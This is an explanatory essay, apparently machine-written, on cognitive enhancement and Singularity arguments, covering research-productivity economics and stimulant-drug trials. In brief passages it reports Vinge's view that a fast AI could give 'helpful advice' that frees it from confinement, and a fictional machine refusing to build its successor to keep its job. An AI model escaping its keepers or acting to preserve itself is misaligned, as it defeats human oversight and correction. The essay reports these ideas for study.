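# Cognitive enhancement, the pace of human progress, and the limits on self-improvement in people and machines

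## The Singularity argument and what it assumes about human minds

Cognitive enhancement is any intervention that raises a healthy person's ability to learn, reason or solve problems, whether by drugs, genes, devices or software. The Singularity is the predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes technical change too fast or too strange for unenhanced people to foresee. Writers on the Singularity argue that people have added to knowledge only as fast as unaided human minds allow, so smarter minds would add to it faster and would in time use what they learned to make themselves even smarter.

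Self-modification is any change an agent makes to its own workings, whether or not the change is an improvement. Recursive self-improvement is improvement that also raises the ability to make the next improvement, and it includes cases where AI systems help people build their successors. An intelligence explosion would be a series of rapidly growing improvements in which each system builds a smarter one. A bound is anything that stops or slows such a series.

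### Two roads to greater intelligence

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would in turn design better ones, and human intellect would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

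Good answered two objections. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that nobody needs a machine as intelligent as a man, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good agreed that such a machine would be a poor investment, but thought it fairly probable that anyone able to build one could reach ultraintelligence at double the cost. The second objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that the machine could still improve itself step by step by acquiring new equipment. Until ultraintelligence arrived, he expected the best intellectual work to come from people and machines in very close partnership, with machines supplying speed and accuracy and people supplying imagination.

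The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gave the idea its best-known form. (His own list of essays, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, has a 1983 column in *Omni* magazine as his first piece in print on the subject.) He named four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise:

- computers that "wake up" and are superhumanly intelligent;
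- large computer networks that do so together with their users;
- interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvements to the natural human intellect.

He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Only the first of these is artificial intelligence in the usual sense. Vinge called work on networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification", and thought it very likely a much easier road to superhumanity than pure AI. He reasoned that humans already have solutions to the hardest development problems, so building up from within should be easier than finding out what a mind is and then constructing one. He claimed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get full marks in any written intelligence test, and he proposed mixed human and computer teams for chess, art and mathematical search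 problems. He wrote much less in the essay about biological improvement, although he did suggest giving developing animal brains access to simulated neural structures.

He had hoped that amplification would also be the safer approach, but he gave up that hope. Amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and people have evolved habits of deadly competition that a mind built from scratch might lack.

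### A speed limit and a horizon

Two different limits on human minds are at work in this reasoning, and they are easy to run together.

One is a limit on speed, since human minds produce knowledge slowly and better minds would produce it faster. Vinge argued for this from evolution. Most animals solve new problems no faster than natural selection can, whereas people can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials much faster still would be as different from past humans as people are from other animals.

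The other is a horizon, meaning that unenhanced people cannot foresee what smarter minds will do. Good touched on this when he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines and asked who he was to guess their principles. It was central for Vinge, who reported that science fiction writers, whose job is to extrapolate technology, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future." They had once set their stories millions of years ahead, but now they found the future unknowable within a few decades.

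A thought experiment of Vinge's shows that a mind could exceed one limit without exceeding the other. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He called a human-equivalent mind that merely runs fast "weak superhumanity" and one that differs in kind "strong superhumanity". A weakly superhuman mind would break the speed limit, but an ordinary person with enough patience could presumably follow its work. Only a strongly superhuman mind would create a horizon that people could not see past even with more time.

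Enhancing people affects each limit differently. If better-reasoning scientists make more discoveries, everyone gets the discoveries, including people who were never enhanced. Foresight does not spread in this way. An enhanced person may see further ahead, but unenhanced people would then have one more person around them whose actions are hard to predict. So enhancement might speed up progress for everyone, but it would move the horizon further away only for the enhanced, and could bring it closer for everyone else. The enhanced would still face a horizon, because they would have the same difficulty predicting whatever minds came after their own.

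Explanation can partly make up for a lack of foresight. Understanding a discovery afterwards is easier than foreseeing it, and a chess amateur who could never have found a grandmaster's move can often follow the explanation. How much explanation can help depends on whether some ideas are altogether beyond human-like minds, a dispute discussed below.

### From research effort to knowledge

Whether more brainpower would lift the speed limit, and for how long, is a question that growth economists have put into an equation. In a form that goes back to the economist Charles Jones's work of the 1990s, it reads:

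dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

- A is the stock of knowledge, or the level of technology, and dA/dt is the amount added to it per year.
- L is research effort, for instance the number of researchers.
- δ (delta) is a constant that converts effort into new knowledge.
- λ (lambda) measures duplication of effort. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers find twice as much. At λ = 0.5 they find only about 1.4 times as much, because they get in each other's way or make the same discovery twice.
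- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. At β = 0 they get no harder, in the sense that a constant effort keeps knowledge growing by the same percentage each year. At β = 1 the same effort adds the same absolute amount each year, which is an ever smaller percentage of the growing total.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, δ · L^λ · A^(−β). Research productivity is this growth rate divided by research effort, so it falls as A rises whenever β is above zero.

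The lasting effect of an enhancement depends on β. Suppose that knowledge grows by 2% a year, that λ = 1, and that a new drug makes each researcher as productive as 1.2 were before. If β = 0, the drug permanently raises growth to 2.4% a year, which is called a growth effect. If β = 1, the number of researchers must rise by 2% a year to keep knowledge growing at 2%. With that increase in researchers, the drug again raises growth to 2.4%, but the rate then drifts back to 2% because the extra discoveries bring researchers to harder problems sooner. The stock of knowledge ends up 20% larger than it would otherwise have been, a lead of about nine years, which is called a level effect. At β = 3, the lasting gain is only about 6%.

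A single round of enhancement therefore changes the long-run growth rate only if ideas do not get harder to find, and economists who have measured research productivity mostly report that they do. Further rounds differ because some of the new knowledge can be used to improve researchers. A then feeds back into L, and growth can keep accelerating if that feedback is strong enough to outweigh β.

The arithmetic treats a smarter researcher as equal to some number of ordinary ones, which may be wrong. Ten average mathematicians may not achieve what one great mathematician can. If better minds reach ideas that no number of ordinary minds would reach, enhancement not only adds to L but also raises δ or lowers β, and the gain could be larger and last longer. We cannot tell from the equation which of these happens, but we can use it to see what someone who expects a lasting acceleration has to establish.

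### The argument in premises

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated the case for an intelligence explosion as a set of premises, so that opponents would have to say which one they reject. He used "AI" for artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's, "AI+" for intelligence greater than the most intelligent human's, and "AI++" for intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

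1. AI will exist within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades of it.
4. So AI++ will arrive too, within centuries or a little longer.

He attached the proviso "absent defeaters" to each of these lines. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a lack of interest or a ban. If he had counted everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, the conclusion would have been close to empty.

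Chalmers supported the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be AI. He also argued that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, intelligent designers should be able to produce it faster. Chalmers (2012) later ranked this evolutionary argument below the emulation argument in his answer to critics, *The Singularity: A Reply*. Intelligence may evolve extremely rarely, and any observers will find themselves on a planet where it did, so the human case is weak evidence that it evolves easily.

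The second premise depends on what he called extendible methods, which someone can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution plausibly qualify. Biological reproduction does not, at least without genetic engineering. Brain emulation on its own does not either, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original.

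The intelligence explosion depends on the third premise. Let AI₁ be the first system more intelligent than its creator, and let δ (a different quantity from the δ in the growth equation) be the size of that gap. Chalmers argued by induction that if each system AIₙ can create an AIₙ₊₁ that exceeds it by at least δ, the sequence will pass any level, including AI++. The induction depends on his proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Intelligence rises a hundredfold in 49 generations if every generation gains 10%, but if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total increase never exceeds about 21%.

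The thesis needs to hold for only one type of system that people can build, over as many generations as superintelligence requires. The argument also does not need a single quantity called intelligence. Chalmers restated it with any capacity G that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and any capacity H that people care about and that rises with G.

From this he derived a list of ways in which the explosion might fail:

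- *Structural obstacles.* Humans may already be near the upper limit of possible intelligence, or may be unable to create anything smarter than themselves, or may be able to do so only with diminishing returns.
- *Correlation obstacles.* A capacity may amplify itself without bringing others along. Programming skill might soar while the ability to do science or make peace stays put.
- *Manifestation obstacles.* The capacity may exist and go unused, because of disasters and shortages of resources (situational defeaters) or because people or machines choose not to proceed or stop others from proceeding (motivational defeaters).

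Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, and motivational defeaters the likeliest of all to stop an explosion.

An enhanced person might find methods of enhancement that nobody else could, and so start a series of improvements. But neurons are slow and the brain's architecture may impose other limits, so Chalmers suspected that enhancement with a biological core would be "at best a first stage". The economist Robin Hanson pointed to the Flynn effect, the rise of about three IQ points per decade in test scores, as a source of ever-growing intelligence that doesn't depend on machines. Chalmers replied that even if the trend lasted three centuries, it would add about 90 points, enough for AI+ but far less than the gap between a human and a mouse.

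A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a sharper test of the argument for humans. The teacher defined a superteacher as someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is part of teaching, a superteacher would train still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. This has the same form as Good's argument, but hardly anyone finds it convincing. Chalmers thought the problem was the proportionality thesis. A teacher who is 10% better does not reliably produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the capacity of the pupil's brain sets a ceiling. He thought a defender of Good's argument could reply that designing AI differs in both respects. That reply is harder to make for enhancement that leaves the brain largely unchanged.

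### Whether the growth would last

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the growth that advocates expect afterwards. Intelligence that grew by 2% a year would need almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Most advocates therefore assume faster growth, often hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. In one model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. Forecasters have wrongly projected such growth before. World population appeared to grow hyperbolically for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known 1960 model projected an infinite population by 2026.

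Thorstad holds that a claim of this size starts with a low probability, so it needs strong evidence, and he gives reasons to expect growth to slow instead. Research is like fishing in a pond that isn't restocked. The easy fish are caught first, which leaves fewer of them for even a cleverer angler. The parts of a process that nobody can speed up also limit the speed of the whole. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's work becomes instantaneous and the last tenth does not change, the algorithm runs only ten times faster. Hardware faces limits such as heat, the cost of chip factories and the size of atoms. Finally, intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

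Thorstad also disputes the evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had supported it by remarking that a relatively small difference in design capacity between Alan Turing and an average human made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when easy discoveries remained, and that it cannot show what happens after many rounds of improvement. The example also conflates intelligence with design capacity. Many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. The distinction matters as much for cognitive enhancement as for machines, because a treatment that raises test scores may leave inventiveness unchanged.

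A defender of the singularity argument can reply in part that falling research productivity does not by itself mean slowing progress. Thorstad himself notes that his claim concerns how much a fixed amount of research yields. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling for decades while productivity in the field fell, because firms kept adding researchers and money. AI researchers that anyone can copy might supply far more effort than firms could get by hiring people. The dispute then depends on whether research effort would grow faster than ideas get harder to find, which neither philosopher measured.

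Defenders of the argument can also question how intelligence is measured. Thorstad cites findings that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in, among other things, chess ratings. But Elo chess ratings are logarithmic in the odds of winning, so 400 extra points mean about ten times better odds, and a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. Chalmers had conceded that his argument could succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a rescaled one, and wanted a measure that fits ordinary intuitions. That seems reasonable, but it means neither side can tell from a graph alone whether growth is "proportionate".

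As a fallback, Chalmers argued that even if thinking methods are already close to the best possible, faster and more numerous minds would produce something similar to an explosion. He imagined a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years. The bottleneck objection is strong here, because the Manhattan Project also had to produce uranium and plutonium in very large factories, and no speed of thought would have finished that in a second.

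On balance, Thorstad makes the strongest version of the hypothesis, rapid growth through many orders of magnitude, look poorly supported. His arguments are weaker against more modest versions. He allows that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Any gain from enhancing human beings would most likely be of that size.

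### Questions that may stay closed

Some philosophers think that human minds cannot answer certain questions at any pace. Colin McGinn introduced the term "cognitive closure" for this in 1989. A mind is closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that property or theory. Much of what people understand is closed to monkeys, and McGinn saw no reason why humans should be the one species without such limits. He suggested that the link between brain and consciousness may have a natural explanation that humans cannot understand.

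The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. He compares them to a universal computer, which can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that human thought reached a similar universality and that the thought of other animals never did. A superintelligence would then differ from people only in speed and memory, and technology can add to both. He thinks that claiming some parts of nature are inexplicable to us for any other reason is no better than appealing to the supernatural.

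Both positions have weaknesses. McGinn cannot confirm that any particular question is closed to us, because we could not tell it from one that is merely very hard. Deutsch's step from computing to understanding is open to doubt, because a clerk could carry out every operation of a program by hand without understanding what it does. "Enough time" may also be longer than a human life. Humans could in principle follow a proof that takes a thousand years to read, but no one lives long enough to finish it.

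The kind of enhancement that would matter depends on which view is right. If Deutsch is right, unenhanced people with good tools and patient explanations can work through whatever lies beyond Vinge's horizon, and better memory and quicker thinking are the right things to enhance. If McGinn is right, some questions are closed to human minds however quickly they think, and only a mind with different concepts could answer them. Torres (2010), in *Will cognitive enhancement technology make us dumber?*, builds on the second possibility. Philosophers sometimes separate problems, which people can solve, from mysteries, which they cannot, and Torres hopes that enhancement would move the boundary. Torres thinks a qualitative change to the mind is the more promising way to do this, although a quantitative one might be enough. Chalmers similarly hopes that if consciousness is too hard for humans to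 understand, superintelligent descendants may make progress on it.

The question in Torres's title comes from the writer Kevin Kelly, who argues that every answer in science raises two or more new questions. If ignorance is the gap between questions asked and questions answered, science expands it, and enhanced scientists would expand it faster. Torres replies that this confuses being unaware of a gap in one's knowledge with being aware of it. People in the Pleistocene had no idea that dark matter existed, while physicists now know that they do not know what it is, which is itself knowledge. The reply seems right for humanity as a whole. But each person's share of total knowledge shrinks as the total grows, and better memory and faster learning would directly help reduce that individual ignorance.

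A mind may also understand a system perfectly and still be unable to predict it. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a conference paper, starts from the view that the main purpose of cognition is to predict the future and plan for it, and argues that better minds gain little where the future is chaotic. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting measurement grow exponentially, so each tenfold improvement in accuracy adds only a fixed amount of time to the forecast. The paper's example is the rule xₜ = xₜ₋₁² − 1.9, with one step per second. An error of one ten-billionth of a metre in the starting position spoils the forecast after 49 seconds. Measuring a million times more accurately extends the forecast to 74 seconds. Even measuring to the Planck length, which is thought to be the smallest measurable length, extends it to only about three times the original 49 seconds.

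In a second experiment, on choices that branch, the chess program Stockfish searched for the best move in 100 half-finished games, with a budget that doubled at each level. Beyond roughly half a million positions, each doubling changed the chosen move in only about 5% of cases. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* concludes that superintelligent machines would be only slightly better than people at predicting and planning.

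That conclusion goes further than the experiments support. By the paper's own estimate, a player who finds a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, wins 60 to 70% of games, which is a decisive advantage over a long contest. Much of science and engineering also doesn't depend on long-range forecasts. A chemist can design a catalyst without knowing next month's weather, and engineers often manage unpredictable systems by correcting them continually, as a thermostat does. The chaos result does establish that part of the limit on forecasting doesn't depend on intelligence. Enhancement will hardly extend how far ahead anyone can predict a chaotic system.

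### Natural, built-in and imposed bounds

The obstacles in these arguments have different sources, which affects who could remove them. Chaos, the speed of neurons, the size of atoms and the growing difficulty of ideas are limits of nature. No one can simply decide to remove them, although people sometimes find a way around them, as when engineers change materials or a laboratory hires more staff. Vinge described a world held back by such a limit, in which designers could not automate the growing complexity of their own work. Hardware would level off, nothing would ever "wake up", and people would probably remember the period as a golden age and also as an end of progress.

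A different kind of limit is a condition built into the system. Good's proviso that the machine be docile is an early example. Chalmers considered several others, which he called internal constraints: an AI without goals of its own, an AI with carefully chosen values, and an AI designed not to want to create successors. Such conditions are hard to preserve, because a system that can change itself may be able to change them too, and each successor has to inherit them. Vinge gave another reason to doubt that built-in rules would last. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, so human competition would favour the rivals.

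The remaining bounds are rules imposed from outside, such as laws, bans and physical confinement. Vinge had little faith in these either. He argued that a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would eventually find some "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free, and that a country that outlawed the research would only ensure that someone else succeeded first. Chalmers thought it entirely possible that people would prevent the development of AI by legal, financial or military means, but not obvious that they could do so indefinitely. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, their consensus was that the United States would not try to prevent it, for fear that a foreign power would build the machine first.

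## What happened as research effort grew in the United States

No one has run a controlled experiment that makes a whole country's scientists more able, so the closest thing to a test of adding brainpower is the United States since the 1930s, where firms and government kept putting more people and money into research. If a shortage of research effort were the only thing limiting knowledge, growth should have sped up considerably over those decades.

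### Measuring effort and results

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones (whose growth equation appears above) and colleagues compared the growth in research effort with its results. They measured effort as an "effective number of researchers", which is research spending divided by the average wage of highly educated workers. A scientist who earns twice that wage counts as two researchers, and spending on equipment counts too. For the economy as a whole, they measured results by the growth of total factor productivity, which is the part of economic growth not explained by increases in labour and capital.

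Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose about 23-fold and research productivity fell about 41-fold. Growth is the product of the two, so it fell by almost half. Bloom and colleagues calculated that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady. In the growth equation, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Their figures give a β of about 3.1 if twice as many researchers find twice as much (λ = 1).

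An average for a whole economy can hide a great deal, so they also studied single technologies:

- *Computer chips.* The number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35% a year from 1971 to 2014. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers at the end as at the beginning.
- *Crops.* Effort to breed better corn and soybean seed rose more than 20-fold between 1969 and 2009, while yields went on growing by only about 1 to 2% a year.
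- *Medicine.* Here they measured effort by publications and clinical trials, and results by the years of life saved as deaths from a disease fell. Research productivity for cancers and heart disease fell by factors of between 1.2 and 25.3, depending on the disease and the measure of effort.

### What counts as an idea

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that these results depend on how one defines an idea. Chip researchers became 18 times less productive if each idea raises the number of transistors on a chip by a fixed percentage, but about 64,000 times more productive if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, because chips were gaining transistors over a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971. Bloom and colleagues chose the percentage definition, which they called convenient, and acknowledged that "Is Exponential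 Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title.

For chips, the growth equation reconciles Guzey and colleagues' two figures, which both follow from the same β. The research staff grew by nearly 7% a year and the transistor count by 35%, and the ratio of those rates gives a β of about 0.2. When β is between 0 and 1, each researcher adds more transistors every year but a smaller percentage of the total. Percentages are the right measure for judging whether enhancement would raise the growth rate, but a poor guide to whether scientists are running out of ideas in the everyday sense.

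The criticism has more force in medicine. Bloom and colleagues measured medical progress in years of life instead of percentages because life expectancy has tended to rise in a straight line. Crop yields also rose in a straight line, but they measured those in percentages. Guzey and colleagues argue that choosing the unit in which past progress looks steady fixes the result in advance, because output then cannot change much and any increase in staff has to appear as a fall in productivity. Using a different unit for medicine, in which each extra year of life takes more ideas than the last, they found that research productivity rose 1.2-fold between 1975 and 2006.

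Guzey and colleagues also doubt that single technologies can settle the matter, since almost every technology slows down eventually and new ones replace it. Bloom and colleagues agree, so they rely on figures for the whole economy. Guzey and colleagues reply that total factor productivity is a terrible measure of innovation because it also moves with regulation, competition and anything else that affects output.

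The agricultural economists Alston and Pardey (2022) point out in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* that Bloom and colleagues divide productivity growth by the number of researchers in the same period, although research affects productivity over many later years and the knowledge it produces becomes obsolete. A lag alone would not remove the trend. If research took 20 years to affect productivity, the effort behind any year's growth would be less than half the effort measured in that year, but the proportion would be about the same in 1950 and 2000. Obsolescence is a more serious problem for the measurement. When pests adapt to a resistant crop, breeders must do new work just to maintain yields, and that work looks unproductive even if it succeeds.

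### More patents, less growth

Research looks more productive when ideas are measured by patents instead of economic growth. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) linked patents to US Census Bureau records on every private firm with employees from 1977 to 2021. They found the familiar divergence, in which spending on research and development tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. But patents per research dollar rose, as did heavily cited patents and "breakthrough" patents per dollar. Earlier economists reported a fall partly because they studied companies listed on the stock market, where Fort and colleagues also found fewer patents per dollar.

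Fort and colleagues also found that in the late 1970s, a firm that doubled its research spending went on to get about 20% more patents, and by the 2010s about 40% more. These are correlations, so something else may have driven both spending and patents. The link between a firm's patents and its later growth in sales per worker did not weaken either, but the growth that firms achieved for reasons other than their own patents fell. One possible explanation they suggest is that firms now benefit less from ideas that arise elsewhere.

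They acknowledge that patents cover only some of the ideas that matter. Other kinds may have become scarcer, but their result still makes a β of 3.1 look less certain. In the growth equation, if each unit of effort yields more new ideas as knowledge accumulates, β must be below 1. It can still be above zero, because the number of patents per dollar can rise while falling as a percentage of all earlier patents. And if the obstacle is turning ideas into growth, abler researchers would produce more inventions without making the economy grow much faster.

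The disagreement is unlikely to end soon. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists at least five measures of research productivity used in the literature, and they do not follow the same trend.

### The burden of knowledge

The fishing-pond effect is one reason ideas might get harder to find. The economist Benjamin Jones (2008) proposes another in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*. Everyone is born with little knowledge and absorbs information at a limited rate. As knowledge accumulates, a newcomer must either study for longer, which leaves less of a career for discovery, or learn a narrower subject and rely on colleagues for the rest. For example, Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor worked out the architecture of the first microprocessor, but they needed Federico Faggin because they did not know how to turn it into a working chip.

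Jones looked for both responses in US patents from 1975 to 1999. Patents do not record the inventor's age, so he wrote a program to search a public-records website by name and postcode, and found birth dates for about 55,000 inventors. The average age at first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and it trended upward in all 36 technology categories. Inventors working alone became about 6% less likely per decade to change fields between patents.

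The inventors whose ages he found were not a random sample, and a first patent only roughly marks the end of training. But Benjamin Jones's *Age and Great Invention* (2010), a separate study of Nobel Prize winners and great inventors, found a similar pattern. These innovators began producing major ideas about eight years later at the end of the twentieth century than at its beginning, and they did not make up for it by achieving more later in life. The later start reduces lifetime output most if raw ability peaks early.

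He estimated how much knowledge an invention rests on by counting the earlier patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Inventions that rest on more knowledge come from larger teams and more specialized inventors, but surprisingly, those inventors are hardly older at their first patent. The average age at first patent is 29 in 31 of the 36 categories, including furniture and nuclear technology. Average team size varies far more, from 1.41 inventors for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs.

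Jones explains the pattern by how people choose careers. Few will train for many extra years unless the field pays better, and if it does, newcomers enter until the pay advantage is gone. Total training therefore ends up about the same in every field, and people in the more demanding fields cope by specializing more narrowly.

A person who learned faster would escape some of this burden. If an enhancement made learning 20% faster, an inventor who would otherwise spend the 11 years from age 18 to 29 in preparation would need a little over nine. If the required training kept growing by 0.66 years per decade, that saving of almost two years would be gone in less than 30 years. But a whole generation of faster learners might not start any earlier. By Jones's reasoning about careers, they would probably train for about as long as people do now and learn more. They could then work in smaller teams,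 and one person could combine facts that are now spread across several specialists.

Jones's model allows the burden of knowledge to operate alongside a growing scarcity of ideas, and a better memory would directly ease only the burden. Faster learning would not make new ideas less scarce, shorten a five-year clinical trial, or stop two laboratories from making the same discovery.

### More researchers and better researchers

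The American record is mainly evidence about the effect of adding research effort, and is weaker evidence about the effect of making researchers better. A country that expands its research workforce may have to recruit people who are less suited to the work than existing researchers. According to Fort and colleagues' summary, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) show that this can temporarily lower average research productivity even if ideas are not getting harder to find. In that case, the record understates the potential gains from making each researcher more able. Counting better-paid researchers as more effort only partly corrects for this, because pay is a rough guide to scientific talent.

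Rising test scores may be weaker evidence about better minds than they first appear. The philosopher James Flynn calculated in the 1980s that average American IQ had risen by about 14 points between 1932 and 1978. Such gains are now called the Flynn effect. His paper *Massive IQ Gains in 14 Nations* (1987) reported that the average score of young Dutch men called up for military service had risen by about 20 points in the 30 years to 1982. If scores follow a bell curve, a 20-point rise increases the share of people above 130 from about 2% to about 25%.

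Flynn did not believe that a quarter of Dutch men had become gifted. He argued that such a rise in real intelligence should have brought a cultural renaissance too great to overlook, and he could find no sign of one. He concluded that the tests measure something only weakly connected with intelligence. Later work found that the gains are largest on abstract puzzles and much smaller on vocabulary and arithmetic, which suggests that schooling and familiarity with this style of thinking account for a good part of them. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues (2004) compared test results from different generations and found that the gains on individual subtests did not fit a simple rise in the abilities those subtests are supposed to measure.

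In some countries the rise has since reversed. The economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) found that Norwegian conscripts' scores rose among men born up to the mid-1970s and fell among those born later. The same rise and fall appeared between older and younger brothers, so the cause must be a change in the men's surroundings, not less able parents having more of the children. Researchers have also reported declines in Denmark and Finland.

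IQ scores are therefore weak evidence for either side. If the rise in scores partly reflected real gains in ability, American research productivity fell even as researchers became more able, which should worry anyone who expects enhancement to speed up progress. If the rise mostly reflected skill at taking tests, the twentieth century included no large trial of greater intelligence.

### What one doubling of ability would do

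Suppose nonetheless that a treatment doubled what every researcher could achieve, but only once. In the growth equation, growth is steady when its rate, δ · L^λ · A^(−β), stays constant, so A^β has to rise in proportion to L^λ. If research effort L grows by n per year, the stock of knowledge A therefore grows by λn/β per year. Multiplying L by m once (here m = 2) eventually raises A^β by a factor of m^λ, and therefore A by a factor of m^(λ/β), compared with what they would have been. The long-run growth rate remains λn/β, because it does not depend on m.

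With m = 2, λ = 1 and β = 3.1, the lasting gain in A is 2^(1/3.1), or about 25%. If growth was 1% a year, it doubles to 2% on the day of the treatment and then drifts back:

| Years after the doubling | Growth per year | Lead in the stock of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 0% |
| 13 | 1.5% | 10% |
| 30 | 1.25% | 16% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 21% |
| Long run | 1.0% | 25% |

Half the extra growth is gone after about 13 years. (That this equals the 13 years in which the United States must double its research effort is a coincidence.)

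At 1% growth, a 25% lead equals about 22 years of progress. With β at 3.1, sustaining that growth already requires research effort to rise by 3.1% a year, which doubles it every 22 years. So doubling everyone's ability moves a society ahead by the time its research effort would have taken to double anyway. This holds for any value of β, as long as growth is steady. It also makes the size of λ less important than it seems. If researchers duplicate each other's work so much that λ is 0.5, the same historical figures imply a β half as large, and the gain is still 25%.

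More elaborate models give the same long-run result. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) adds investment in physical capital to a model of this type. More efficient research still raises long-run levels, and may have large effects in the transition, but does not change the long-run growth rate.

A lower β would lengthen the timescale considerably. If β were 0.5, which would fit Fort and colleagues' patent results, one doubling would eventually raise the stock of knowledge fourfold, and the extra growth would take about 80 years to halve. This is still a level effect, but the people living through it could hardly tell it from a permanent rise in growth.

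The rise would be permanent if enhancement kept compounding, so that each generation of researchers was more able than the last by a similar percentage. If ability doubled every 25 years, effective research effort would grow by an extra 2.8% a year. With β at 3.1, this would add about 0.9 percentage points to annual growth for as long as the doublings continued. The effect therefore depends heavily on the generation time, which is how long one round of improvement takes. On Bloom and colleagues' figures, a country that stopped adding researchers would have to double its researchers' ability every 13 years to keep growth from falling.

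The other is a lower β. If it fell from 3.1 to 1.55 and research effort kept growing as before, long-run growth would double from 1% to 2% a year. Greater intelligence might lower β by producing theories that replace many special cases with one rule, because students would then have less to learn before they could contribute. Such theories appear occasionally, but the age at first patent in Jones's data kept rising, which suggests that in the late twentieth century they were not simplifying knowledge as fast as it grew.

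## Stimulant drugs in healthy people

Researchers can test drugs more directly than any other form of cognitive enhancement, because they can give the same person a drug one week and a placebo the next. Most of the trials test three prescription stimulants: methylphenidate (Ritalin) and dextroamphetamine, which doctors prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and modafinil, which they prescribe for narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep during the day. Healthy students and employees also take them as "smart drugs". All three act on dopamine and norepinephrine, chemical messengers that affect motivation and alertness. A pill that made researchers much more capable could raise research effort within a few years, because it would not require a new generation to grow up first.

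### The knapsack trial

Most earlier trials used simple laboratory tests, such as pressing a button when a light appears. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, chose the knapsack problem because they wanted a task as hard as the problems people meet at work. The solver is given a set of items, each with a weight and a value, and must find the most valuable selection that stays under a weight limit. An obvious method is to pack the items with the most value per kilogram first, but this can fail. Suppose the limit is 10 kg, one item weighs 6 kg and is worth $66, and two others weigh 5 kg and are worth $50 each. Someone using this method packs the $66 item and has no room for another, but the two lighter items are worth $100 together. With 12 items there are 4,096 possible selections, so people need a systematic way to search.

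Forty healthy volunteers aged 18 to 35, 23 of them women, came to four sessions at least a week apart. Each took all three drugs and a placebo, one per session, in random order. Neither the volunteers nor the staff knew which capsule was which. The single doses were at the high end of what doctors prescribe. Ninety minutes after taking the capsule, the volunteers began a set of eight knapsack problems with 10 or 12 items, each of which they attempted twice. They had four minutes per attempt and rarely needed all of it.

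The volunteers found the best selection about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change that. The value they packed was slightly lower on the drugs. But they worked harder for it, as the estimates for each drug show:

| Drug | Dose | Extra time per attempt | Extra moves per attempt | Correlation with productivity on placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 30 mg | 29 seconds | 6.1 | −0.43 |
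| Dextroamphetamine | 15 mg | 19 seconds | 7.2 | −0.21 |
| Modafinil | 200 mg | 9 seconds | 1.9 | −0.55 |

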